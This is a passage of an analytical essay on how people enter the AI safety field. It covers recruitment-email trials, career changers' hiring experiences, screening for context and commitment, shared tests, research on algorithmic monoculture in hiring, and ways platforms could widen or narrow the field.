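Linos also describes a trial that changed who passed rather than who applied. The police in Avon and Somerset, in England, tested candidates online on how they would handle situations at work. Ethnic minorities made up 2.5% of the force and 6.8% of the local population.

All 1,673 candidates in the trial took the same test, but a random group received a different email introducing it. The usual email was formal and warned that there was no appeals process. The new one congratulated candidates on reaching this stage and asked them to think about why being a police constable mattered to them and their community.

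The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was 40.6% with the usual email and 61.6% with the new one. For other candidates it was nearly the same with both emails, at 58.2% and 58.5%. The new email therefore raised the number of minority candidates who passed by about half, without any extra applications and without reducing other candidates' chances.

This is a very large effect for a few sentences, and Linos said the trial needed repeating. It also measured only performance on the test, so it can't show that the extra candidates became good officers. They didn't spend longer preparing for the test or taking it. Their answers improved most on communication and empathy, and thinking about their reasons for joining may have helped with that.

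SPAR has enough applicants to test a friendlier email easily. Even if the wording didn't affect the results, applicants would probably prefer the friendlier version.

### What is missing from the AI safety figures

The calculation at the start of this section requires the number of people who applied and the number who got in for each of two groups. Nobody seems to have published these numbers for AI safety by sex, age, country, academic discipline or ties to effective altruism. MATS has published offer rates by research subject, and a similar table for applicants' backgrounds would show whether its screening changes the mix of people who get in.

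The older surveys can't supply the missing information about who wants to enter the field. Linda, who worked on AI Safety Support's 2021 survey, estimated in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* that about half of the survey's respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. A mention in another video might have drawn a different mix of respondents.

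The same analysis, which used a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, found that those with five years' experience or less saw more danger in advanced AI than their senior colleagues did. People who had been undergraduates in North America were also more worried than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. Outreach that starts with extreme risk might therefore attract more people from these two groups, even if it is meant for everyone. The survey measured opinions rather than applications, however, and much has changed since 2022.

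Animal Advocacy Careers provides a clearer example from another field. Women made up 73% of applicants to its online course and 56% of applicants for its career calls. Staff at animal advocacy nonprofits are about 70% female, while the effective altruism community is about 70% male. Although the course taught ideas from effective altruism, the gender balance of its applicants was much closer to that of the animal movement.

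The same organisation offered both services at about the same time, so what a platform offers matters as well as who runs it. The applicants for calls tended to know more about effective altruism already, which may explain why more of them were men. Staff chose at random whom to help, so the people they invited should have been a similar mix to those who applied. An AI safety course for lawyers or nurses might change who works in the field in a similar way, if employers hired the people who took it.

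### What career changers report

Without figures on pass rates, the best evidence about outsiders comes from interviews. For a 2026 study of career changers, two people who were trying to enter AI safety interviewed 18 experienced professionals and seven people involved in hiring. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government, health care and technology.

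Five of the people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test candidates' values but mostly tested their familiarity with the community. Interviewers asked which events candidates had attended and which programmes they had completed, and listened for the right vocabulary. Someone at a matching service had to screen people for "taste" and "judgment", although nobody had defined either.

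Three organisations also found it hard to assess qualifications from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. A product specialist with ten years' experience was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could tell her what. After the study came out, a reader with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had called former government staff too rigid for AI work. Public health staff often have to act quickly with little information, and many AI safety organisations say they want people who can do that.

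Employers have some reason to be wary of an impressive CV. One recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Another organisation found that some people with strong operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background did very well. These cases are a good reason to test people's work, but they do little to justify asking which conferences people have been to.

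Entry also costs money. At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs, and others had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and unpaid projects. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Three said they could afford the transition but knew people who couldn't. Seven eventually felt unable to keep investing in it, and five turned to setting up their own projects.

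*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes in detail a freelance web designer's attempt to enter the field. Emily Marais became worried about AI after watching a video about the AI 2027 scenario. She took an introductory course on effective altruism, had two career advice calls, and redesigned websites for two organisations without pay. Advisers and people at a conference told her that the field needed her skills. After six months she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

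The video changed what Marais wanted to do, and the advisers helped her act on it. But they couldn't create a paid job by encouraging her, and much of the advice was about how to show commitment. People repeatedly told her to write in public, which she thought made little sense for someone like an operations specialist. Ben West, who hires generalists, agreed in a comment that candidates should instead show that they can do the job they want.

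West also explained why it is hard to advertise for highly skilled generalists. Calling a job "senior" puts off talented young people, while asking for someone "highly skilled" mainly selects for confidence. Asking for people who have done the same work before excludes anyone who could learn it. He could ask people he trusts for referrals, but then he wouldn't hire from outside his circle. A sensible employer can therefore end up with mostly insiders without wanting to.

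### An earlier study, and the limits of both

The same pair published an earlier study of generalist hiring. They contacted about 20 organisations and counted eight interviews, including a second interview with one person and a written reply from another. Almost everyone who took part said or implied that employers mostly found generalists through personal connections. Some had tried open hiring rounds but got few applications, or heard from people who knew too little about the field.

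This partly conflicts with the later study, in which employers described hundreds of applications for a single post, perhaps because some organisations are much better known than others. One leader in the earlier study said hiring was no longer a problem, because a referral had filled the last difficult vacancy. An employer in that position has little reason to learn how to assess outsiders, and an outsider who might have been a better hire never hears about the job.

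Participants also thought the field was short of older people with experience of government, business or large institutions. One said their colleagues in AI safety were much younger on average than those in any other sector they had worked in. That is probably true, but one person's remark can't show how large the age gap is, or whether older people apply less often or get rejected more often.

Both studies depend on people who chose to talk. Most of the career changers in the later study had responded to the first article, which was about how hard it is for generalists to enter the field. People who found a job quickly had less reason to get in touch, and those who gave up early may never have seen the article. The researchers didn't separate people who had found jobs from those still looking. They also admit that their own experience inclines them to see a problem.

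We can't infer from seven people out of 18 that about 40% of experienced professionals reach a point where they can't go on. Employers' accounts are more useful, because an employer who admits to asking about community events is describing her own practice. But a handful of interviews can show only that the practice exists, not how common it is.

### Should employers ask for context and commitment?

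Employers have two reasons for preferring insiders. One is context, meaning knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations and disputes. The other is commitment to reducing the risks from AI. (Employers often call this "alignment", but they don't mean aligning AI systems.) Some participants in the earlier study thought that hiring managers confuse the two and take a candidate's unfamiliarity with the field as a sign of weak commitment.

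How much context someone needs depends on the job. A commenter on Marais's post pointed out that a grantmaker has to judge whether a line of research is likely to work, while a communications officer only has to understand her own organisation's research well enough to explain it. A test of context therefore tests a grantmaker on the work itself, but it mostly tests a communications officer on things she could learn after she starts.

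Hiring an outsider who has to learn on the job can lose an employer less work than leaving the post empty. If she works at half speed for her first eight weeks, the employer loses four weeks of work. If the employer waits three more months for an insider, it loses about thirteen. In the earlier study, one organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions. She learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. This is only one case, and participants disagreed about whether research managers would struggle without a background in research.

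Commitment is harder to learn. The same commenter argued that people with a long history in the community are less likely to leave for a better-paid job, which matters a great deal to an organisation of five people. Employers also worry about training someone who then goes to work on capabilities, though this risk is much smaller with a web designer or an HR manager than with a machine learning researcher. Many would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person, since a bad hire can do harm as well as waste money.

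The Zambian result suggests that some of this screening may be unnecessary. A lawyer's decision to give up a large salary for a job at a small nonprofit is better evidence of commitment than attending a conference. Some participants in the earlier study likewise said that people rarely apply for these jobs at current salaries unless they care about the problem. This argument holds only where the job is a sacrifice. Someone who accepts $350,000 or more from Anthropic may be deeply committed, but the employer can infer very little from the acceptance alone.

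Unpaid work is a less reliable sign of commitment than a pay cut, because it also depends on savings. An accountant whose husband earns enough for both of them can volunteer for six months, while an equally committed accountant supporting two children can't. Another commenter said her mentor was leaving the field because she needed to earn money for her family. Marais wondered whether favouring people who can withstand uncertainty might be partly appropriate, since AI safety depends on a small number of donors. It may be appropriate when choosing someone to found an organisation, but a bookkeeper doesn't seem to need that ability.

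Screening also rewards mere membership when it relies on signs that only members have, such as attendance at last year's retreat. Interviewers could use questions that outsiders can answer too. To assess commitment, they could ask what the candidate would give up for this work, or what would change the candidate's mind about the danger. To assess context, they could send the candidate two articles and ask where the two conflict.

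Employers with enough hires could check whether their screening questions predict job performance. They would score context, commitment and a work test separately, hide each score from the people marking the others, and compare all three with performance a year later. They would also have to hire a few people who did well on the work test but badly on context, because otherwise they would never learn how such people perform. A small nonprofit would need many years to collect enough cases, so several would have to pool their results.

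### One test for many employers

An interviewee in the later study suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a former route into the US federal government. Graduates in any subject took the same national assessment, which tested whether they could write, analyse a problem, make recommendations and work well with others. Those who passed had a qualification that every federal agency recognised. They then spent two paid years at an agency, during which both sides could find out whether they suited each other.

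The interviewee said the programme assumed that people's earlier education or work had prepared them, and that they mainly needed a way in. This approach is quite different from asking an experienced manager to take an introductory course, join a fellowship and volunteer for several months before an employer will consider her.

A common test could save applicants a lot of time. If 500 people each apply for the same ten jobs and each application takes four hours, they spend a total of 20,000 hours. Taking one four-hour test instead would reduce the total to 2,000 hours, and employers could then interview the people who did best. Outsiders would gain most, because insiders already have references that employers recognise.

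A shared assessment would be harder to run in AI safety than in the federal government, where one employer could decide that all its agencies would accept the result. Some AI safety organisations put commitment first, while others care more about professional skill. They would probably agree most easily on a work test for operations jobs, since participants in the earlier study already relied on such tests. Each employer could still ask about commitment at its own interview.

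Passing the test would also have to give people a real chance of a job. If 500 people passed and employers had 50 jobs, most would gain only another line on their CVs. Organisations could avoid this by committing a number of vacancies before the test and setting the pass mark to match.

The two paid years may be the more valuable part of the model. A small organisation can't promise a stranger two years' pay, but it could offer a contract for a few weeks' work. One commenter on Marais's post suggested hiring outsiders to write a communications strategy or improve a recruitment process. The organisation would get something useful and see how the person works, and the person would be paid. Marais is considering a service that connects freelancers with AI safety organisations for this kind of work.

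Before relying on a common test, employers should try it on insiders and outsiders they are already hiring by other means, without letting the scores affect their decisions. A year later, they could compare the work of insiders and outsiders who got the same score. If the outsiders do better work, the test is underrating them, and employers should change it before using it to reject anyone.

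## Whether shared matching tools make the field more alike

The people in a field can grow more alike in their backgrounds, their jobs, or their beliefs, and one kind of similarity doesn't imply the others. A fellowship might recruit from thirty countries and then have everyone work on interpretability, while an institute that hires only Oxford graduates might employ people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Data on who enters the field, or on how many become research fellows, therefore isn't enough to tell whether they think alike or whether the field is short of new ideas.

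### Several employers, one judgement

In shared screening, several employers or programmes rely on the same data, referees or criteria to choose people. The main worry is that their mistakes will then fall on the same people, even if each employer makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose three employers are considering the same suitable candidate, and each mistakenly rejects half of all suitable candidates. If they judge her independently, the chance that all three reject her is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. If they all rely on the same score, the chance is one in two, because a bad score leads all three to reject her.

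Employers usually share only part of the process. Suppose all three first consult the same database, where mistaken comments lead them to drop 20% of suitable candidates. They then interview the rest independently, and each rejects 37.5% of them. Each employer still turns away half of the suitable candidates, but about 24% now get no offer from anyone:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³ ≈ 0.24

That is nearly twice the rate with no sharing at all.

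Talent Commons could make the field more alike if employers came to trust it enough. But employers already share some signals without it, because many know what admission to MATS means. One experienced hiring manager thought their team might have overlooked two or three of four good recruits if the person reading the CVs hadn't understood what made them stand out. A candidate from a less familiar programme risks being overlooked in this way by every employer.

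*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom everyone rejects by the share expected if decisions were independent. In the example, this ratio is 1 if the employers judge independently, about 1.9 if they share the database, and 4 if they share a single score.

They also tested whether machine learning models with shared ingredients fail the same people. Models trained on the same examples generally shared more failures than models trained on different ones. Building on the same underlying AI model had mixed effects, and in one test on photographs, models built this way shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch. Several AI safety platforms now use AI to sort candidates, and these mixed results suggest that they would have to compare their decisions to find out whether using a common model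 makes them repeat each other's mistakes. In the test on census data, the repeated failures also fell on particular individuals much more than on racial groups, so a check for bias against groups could miss them.

### Evidence from 3.4 million job applicants

The best real data come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. For each client, it trains a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database, based on how they play. It then applies the model to applicants. It keeps each applicant's results for 330 days and reuses them if the applicant applies elsewhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics records on 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers.

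On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If each position had rejected applicants independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, also more than chance would explain. Few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers, so most of the excess came from different models using the same game results.

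It is less clear how much of the pattern was due to the shared vendor. Some people are worse at most jobs, and independent employers would tend to reject them too. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. But the researchers had tried to make the applications equally appealing, so the firms had little reason to agree about which were weak. Real applicants differ much more. The comparison shows that repeated rejection isn't inevitable, but it can't separate the effect of sharing a vendor from real differences in ability.

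Applying more widely would have helped most people. When the company ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But if people had applied only for the kinds of job that similar applicants chose, they would have needed 25 applications to cut the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. A research manager in AI safety may struggle to find 25 suitable vacancies.

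### Who gets the jobs

Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture needn't leave more people without work. If 100 people want ten jobs, 90 will not get one however the employers choose. In the three-employer example, independent judgement gets seven in eight suitable people hired only if there is a job for everyone who passes.

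Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, show that when employers share a score, the same people pass everywhere. Each of them can take only one job, so employers lower their pass mark until they have filled every post. Sharing a score therefore changes who is hired but not how many people are.

This reassurance is weaker in AI safety, because many employers would rather leave a post empty than lower their standards. Some highly selective fellowships make fewer offers than they have places. If several of them relied on the same mistaken score, they might leave more places empty, which would make the field smaller. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that employers who all pursue the same candidates may fail to hire anyone.

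Even when every job is filled, shared screening can lead to worse hires. Suppose two employers have one job each, and there are three candidates, two good and one weak. Any evaluation ranks the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 50% of the time, and is equally likely to rank either good candidate above the other. If the employers share a ranking, they hire the top two, so they hire the weak candidate 50% of the time. If each makes its own ranking, that falls to 48%, because the second employer's ranking is independent of the first's. Even a slightly more accurate shared ranking, which put the weak candidate last 51% of the time, would lead to the weak candidate being hired 49% of the time, still more often than with the two separate rankings.

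Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two employers hiring from the same pool of candidates. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some shared algorithm, more accurate than either employer's own staff, that each employer would do better to adopt whatever the other did. Yet both would hire better people if neither adopted it. So a tool that makes each employer more accurate isn't necessarily good for the field.

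With many employers, the advantage of separate judgements can be much larger. Suppose Alice is a better candidate than Bob, but any one assessment has a 25% chance of ranking Bob higher. If many employers assess them independently, either can get an offer from one very good result, so their best results matter most. As the number of employers grows, the chance that Bob's best result beats Alice's falls towards zero. Peng and Garg find that, in the limit, employers hire only the best candidates, even though no single employer can assess people accurately. This depends on extreme errors being rare. If weak candidates sometimes got assessments that were far too high, more assessments would lead to more of them being hired by luck.

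### What shared evaluation has in its favour

Shared evaluation also has advantages for applicants. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, because if one employer wants them, all employers do. With separate evaluations, more people have to settle for a less preferred employer because their first choice didn't want them.

A shared evaluation also removes the advantage of applying for many jobs. Suppose each employer accepts 10% of equally good applicants. If employers decide independently, someone with time for seven applications has a 52% chance of at least one offer, while someone with time for only two has a 19% chance. If employers share a score and keep the same pass mark, both applicants have a 10% chance. Both chances rise if employers lower the pass mark to fill their posts. This would help a parent whose full-time job may not leave time for many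 applications. Peng and Garg mention a similar inequality in American university admissions, where people who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

Employers can limit the harm too. If everyone uses the same ranking, an employer that learns something new about the candidates can hire good people its rivals have overlooked. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that, when employers can choose between shared and separate rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible, and usually much closer to the best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that its model of hiring seems to carry no grave risk, though it leaves open whether other models do. But half is a weak guarantee, and a nonprofit with five staff may not have time to look for people its rivals have missed.

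A better remedy is for employers to share several independent assessments of each candidate instead of one. Hedden and Raghavan simulated the hiring of 1,000 candidates in three ways. Employers chose best when they all used the average of many independent assessments, nearly as well when each used its own, and worst when they all used a single assessment. Averaging works because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If four independent assessments are each typically wrong by 10 points, their average is typically wrong by about five.

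Talent Commons could apply this by keeping each programme's assessment separate and asking assessors to write theirs before they read anyone else's. Otherwise the second assessor may repeat the first one's mistake, and the two assessments will look independent. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that collecting so many assessments is practical in most industries. It might be easier in AI safety, where fellowships already assess thousands of people and the main extra work would be recording their assessments in a form that others can use. A shared record would also make mistakes easier to find and correct, if someone checks it.

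### Training for research and for everything else

Kairos and Constellation estimate about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows in 2026, so about 87% of fellows are training for research. McAleese counts only about 55% of the field's posts as technical. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since some policy work is also research and many operations staff never do a fellowship, but the gap is large.

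In 2025, a newcomer who had spent six months applying unsuccessfully to fellowships argued that the imbalance towards research fellowships does lasting damage. The newcomer had counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. The newcomer argued that the field therefore turns away people who aren't quite good enough at research but would be outstanding at advocacy, while others conclude that research is the only way in. In this account, former research fellows then get many of the management jobs because employers already know and trust them.

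80,000 Hours reports two cases that support the argument. A round of the policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, attracted thousands of applications, but when IAPS advertised for someone to help run the fellowship, only a few qualified people applied. Most participants in Pathfinder, a Kairos programme for organisers of student groups, have gone into research even though their experience suits them to fieldbuilding.

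The experienced hiring manager disagreed about management jobs, and would pick a former research fellow over someone with a business degree and years of management experience. They could teach the researcher to manage people, but couldn't teach the business graduate enough technical understanding to decide what a research team should do. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, and described teaching maths to non-technical staff at one organisation until all of them dropped out. The newcomer was persuaded, but the argument is about people who lead research teams. A finance director or an events manager needs much less technical knowledge.

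Another reason operations has so few programmes is that employers are reluctant to take on beginners for this work. A trainee who mishandles the payroll harms the whole organisation, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

Fieldbuilders have started to respond. In April 2026, Kairos argued that generalists had replaced researchers as the field's biggest shortage. Kairos and Constellation have since launched the Generator Residency for generalists, and MATS has added a track for founders and fieldbuilders. Kairos reports that many more people are moving from research into generalist work. It also plans to open an incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027, partly because it thinks non-technical projects get too little support. Journalists already had the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains them and supports them while they work in newsrooms.

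### When everyone follows the same advice

Ideas about what the field lacks can change quickly. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed AI safety experts about which groups they most wanted to recruit. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Less than three years later, Kairos thought the supply of researchers had improved so much that generalists were harder to find. Only 19 of the 54 people invited had answered the survey, and Kairos was making its own judgement, so the two can't be compared directly. But they are what we would expect if recruiters had greatly reduced one shortage and then noticed another.

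They could also go too far. Suppose 1,000 people enter training each year, and employers want 600 researchers and 400 generalists. At first, 800 people choose research and 200 choose generalist work, so employers are short of 200 generalists. Three platforms notice the shortage, and each persuades 200 people to switch:

| | Researchers | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Employers want | 600 | 400 |
| Before the advice | 800 | 200 |
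| If 200 people switch | 600 | 400 |
| If 600 people switch | 200 | 800 |

Each platform's advice was sensible on its own, but together the platforms replaced a shortage of 200 generalists with a shortage of 400 researchers. By the time employers notice, the next group has probably started training too. In the Danish trial, job advice helped people most where few of their neighbours had received it, which is a similar effect on a smaller scale.

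The field is a long way from training too many fellows for work other than research. Even if programmes trained twice as many, there would still be more than three research fellows for each of them. The greater danger is that "generalist" is so broad a word that advice to become one could bring in many more recent graduates while employers keep searching for an experienced head of operations. Something similar happened in effective altruism around 2019.

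Platforms could avoid much of this by describing a shortage precisely. "Four institutes in Washington need a finance director with ten years' experience" is harder to misapply than "the field needs generalists". With a date and a number, readers could tell whether the advice is still current and how many people should follow it. Platforms could also tell each other how many people they are steering towards each kind of work. Someone who enjoys research and is good at it should probably not give it up because of a shortage that may end before she finishes retraining.

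### How a field comes to share its ideas

A platform can affect which beliefs are common in a field by choosing whom to help. Suppose 1,000 well-informed people apply for a programme, and half expect AGI within ten years. The programme accepts 8% of those who do and 2% of those who don't. It admits 40 people from the first group and ten from the second, so 80% of its fellows expect AGI within ten years. A later survey of the fellows would find strong agreement, mostly because of how they were selected.

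The field can also become more alike without anyone setting out to exclude dissenters. 80,000 Hours chooses whom to advise partly based on their outlook, and hiring managers recommend the same few introductory courses. Coefficient Giving funds many of the programmes, and Kairos has thanked the funder's staff for substantially shaping the strategy behind its new plans. The advice may have been excellent, but programmes that take advice from the same funder may be less independent of one another than they appear.

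Critics of the field can reasonably say that its members' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because programmes choose people partly for accepting the conclusion. The agreement would be much stronger evidence if members had examined the arguments separately and reached the same conclusion. But this selection doesn't show that the conclusion is false. An organisation that exists to reduce a danger can't be expected to recruit people who think the danger is imaginary, though it can recruit people who accept the danger but disagree about how soon it will arrive, what might cause it, and which research would help.

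Justen and colleagues asked experts about the influence of effective altruism. Most of those who answered thought it generally improved people's work on AI safety, because it taught them to reason well, take risks seriously and set sensible priorities. Some also thought it gave the field a bad reputation and steered promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work. The results are probably too favourable, since staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism chose whom to invite and were less likely to know the movement's critics. Even so, the experts who worked on governance felt most strongly that AI safety should include many more people who aren't interested in effective altruism.

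### Why research benefits from disagreement

Researchers rarely know in advance which approach will work, and early results can make a good approach look bad. Suppose a promising method looks useless in 30% of first studies. If five research groups all rely on the same study, there is a 30% chance that all of them abandon the method. If each group runs its own study and ignores the others' results, the chance that all five abandon it is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

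Hedden and Raghavan prove a more general version of this. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options, each picking whichever has done better so far. When everyone sees all the results, an unlucky start can make everyone give up on the better option, and because nobody tries it again, nobody discovers the mistake. Over a long enough period, separate groups that don't see each other's results are collectively more likely to identify the better option. The model suits research better than hiring, because two employers can't hire the same person full-time but any number of researchers can work on the same idea. Hedden and Raghavan also cite the philosopher Philip Kitcher, and Hong and Page, who argue that people who think differently explore more possibilities in science.

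But the five separate groups run five studies to learn what they might have learned from one, and a field of little more than a thousand people is too small to repeat everything. Researchers who share definitions and methods can compare their results, build on one another's work and train newcomers faster. All of this matters more to people who think AGI may arrive within a decade, because they have less time to duplicate work or to recover if everyone has backed the wrong approach.

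A field can get most of the benefit of variety without splitting into isolated groups. Hedden and Raghavan cite several results showing that a little variety can be enough, such as a few people who ignore the usual advice or enjoy taking risks. A fellowship could reserve three of its 30 places for projects that most of its mentors think are unlikely to work but can't rule out. Platforms could introduce newcomers to researchers who disagree with each other instead of sending everyone to the same few. Scientists also have some incentive to vary their work, since the second person to make a discovery gets little credit. But a beginner who needs a mentor may have to choose from topics the mentors already like.

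### How platforms could widen the field

Without a shared platform, hiring managers in AI safety often ask friends whom they would recommend. People who know each other tend to recommend the same candidates, so employers who hire this way don't judge independently and tend to make the same mistakes. A public job board or candidate database could make the field more varied by reaching people who have no friends in it.

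Whether shared matching tools make the field more alike depends on whether anyone considers less familiar candidates. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes hiring as a balance between choosing the kinds of people who have done well before and trying other kinds to find out how good they are. Ordinary screening algorithms only select the kinds who have done well before. If an algorithm gives people from an unfamiliar background low scores, nobody interviews them, and the algorithm never gets the data that would correct those scores.

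Li and colleagues built an algorithm that gives candidates extra credit when their prospects are uncertain:

score = estimated chance of success + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose a former research fellow has an estimated 70% chance of succeeding at interview, and the employer has seen enough similar people for the estimate to be accurate within five points. A labour organiser has an estimated 60% chance, but the employer has hardly ever interviewed one, so the estimate could be wrong by 20 points. Adding those margins as the bonus gives the fellow a score of 75 and the organiser a score of 80, so the organiser gets the interview. If organisers then do badly, the uncertainty shrinks and their bonus disappears.

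*Hiring As Exploration* tested this on records of applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The applicants the exploring algorithm chose for interview were more likely to be hired than those the company had chosen by its usual methods. Ordinary algorithms also raised the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. In a simulation, the exploring algorithm was also better at detecting when a group's prospects had changed, which matters for AI safety because the field's needs change quickly. However, being hired depends on the company's own interviewers, so the result doesn't show that these people did better work.

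Most AI safety employers hire too few people to learn this way, but a platform could do it for them. If headhunters at 80,000 Hours had added three people with unusual backgrounds to the list for each of the 187 searches they ran in one quarter of 2026, they would have put more than 500 such people in front of employers. The headhunters could choose the three at random from everyone who meets the basic requirements, then record who got an interview and who got the job. They should tell employers which names are experimental, so that a bad fit doesn't make employers distrust the whole list.

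An employer that hires someone from an unfamiliar profession takes the risk itself, but every employer benefits from what it learns. *Exploration for Human Capital*, a study of people hired from business schools, found that firms were less willing to hire candidates when they were unsure whether the candidates would fit the industry, particularly when staff were costly to dismiss and replace. Firms valued trial periods as a way to find out more. A funder could therefore pay for a three-month trial when an AI safety organisation hires someone from an unfamiliar profession, on condition that the organisation reports how it went. If the organisation paid part of the salary, this would probably cost less than the $40,800 that MATS spends on each extra fellow.

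### What data would show narrowing

Each kind of sameness needs its own measurements, repeated over several years.

| Kind of sameness | What to measure | Who could supply the data |
|---|---|---|
| People | Backgrounds of applicants and of those accepted, for each programme | Fellowships, advisers and headhunters |
| Occupations | Jobs that entrants take, compared with vacancies still open after six months | Employers and job boards |
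| Ideas | Topics and methods of research, who works with whom, and what people believed before and after joining | Published papers and programme surveys |

Platforms already hold much of this data in their application records. Research papers are public, so anyone could track whether their topics are becoming more concentrated. The hardest part would be measuring people's beliefs before they join. A survey of people already in the field can't show whether they changed their minds or programmes selected them because they already agreed.

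Averages for the whole field could hide the problem. Overall, pymetrics' models recommended applicants from each racial group at similar enough rates to pass the usual American test for discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Likewise, a field could look balanced overall because one programme admits mostly lawyers and another mostly engineers, even though a lawyer who wants to do technical work has almost no chance.

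Programmes would have to compare their applicant records to detect shared screening. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to three fellowships, each of which makes 100 offers. If the fellowships judge independently, about 271 people get at least one offer and about one person gets all three. If they use the same ranking, 100 people get three offers each and the other 900 get none. The number of people who get at least one offer is a more useful measure here than the number rejected by every programme, since selective programmes reject most people anyway.

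Some overlap in who gets offers would be a good sign, because fellowships should often agree about outstanding applicants. To find out whether they agree for good reasons, staff could follow people who narrowly missed out everywhere and compare their later work with that of people who got several offers. The comparison would have to account for the training and contacts that the successful applicants gained.

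Even a clear trend wouldn't show that platforms had caused it, since news about AI and employers' demands also affect who applies. Talent Commons is still small, and Kairos expects many more organisations to join. Kairos could test the database's effect by admitting them in a random order. If offers became more concentrated on the same people at the organisations that joined first than at those still waiting, the database would be the likely cause. Kairos would need to start before most organisations had joined, while there were still enough left for comparison.
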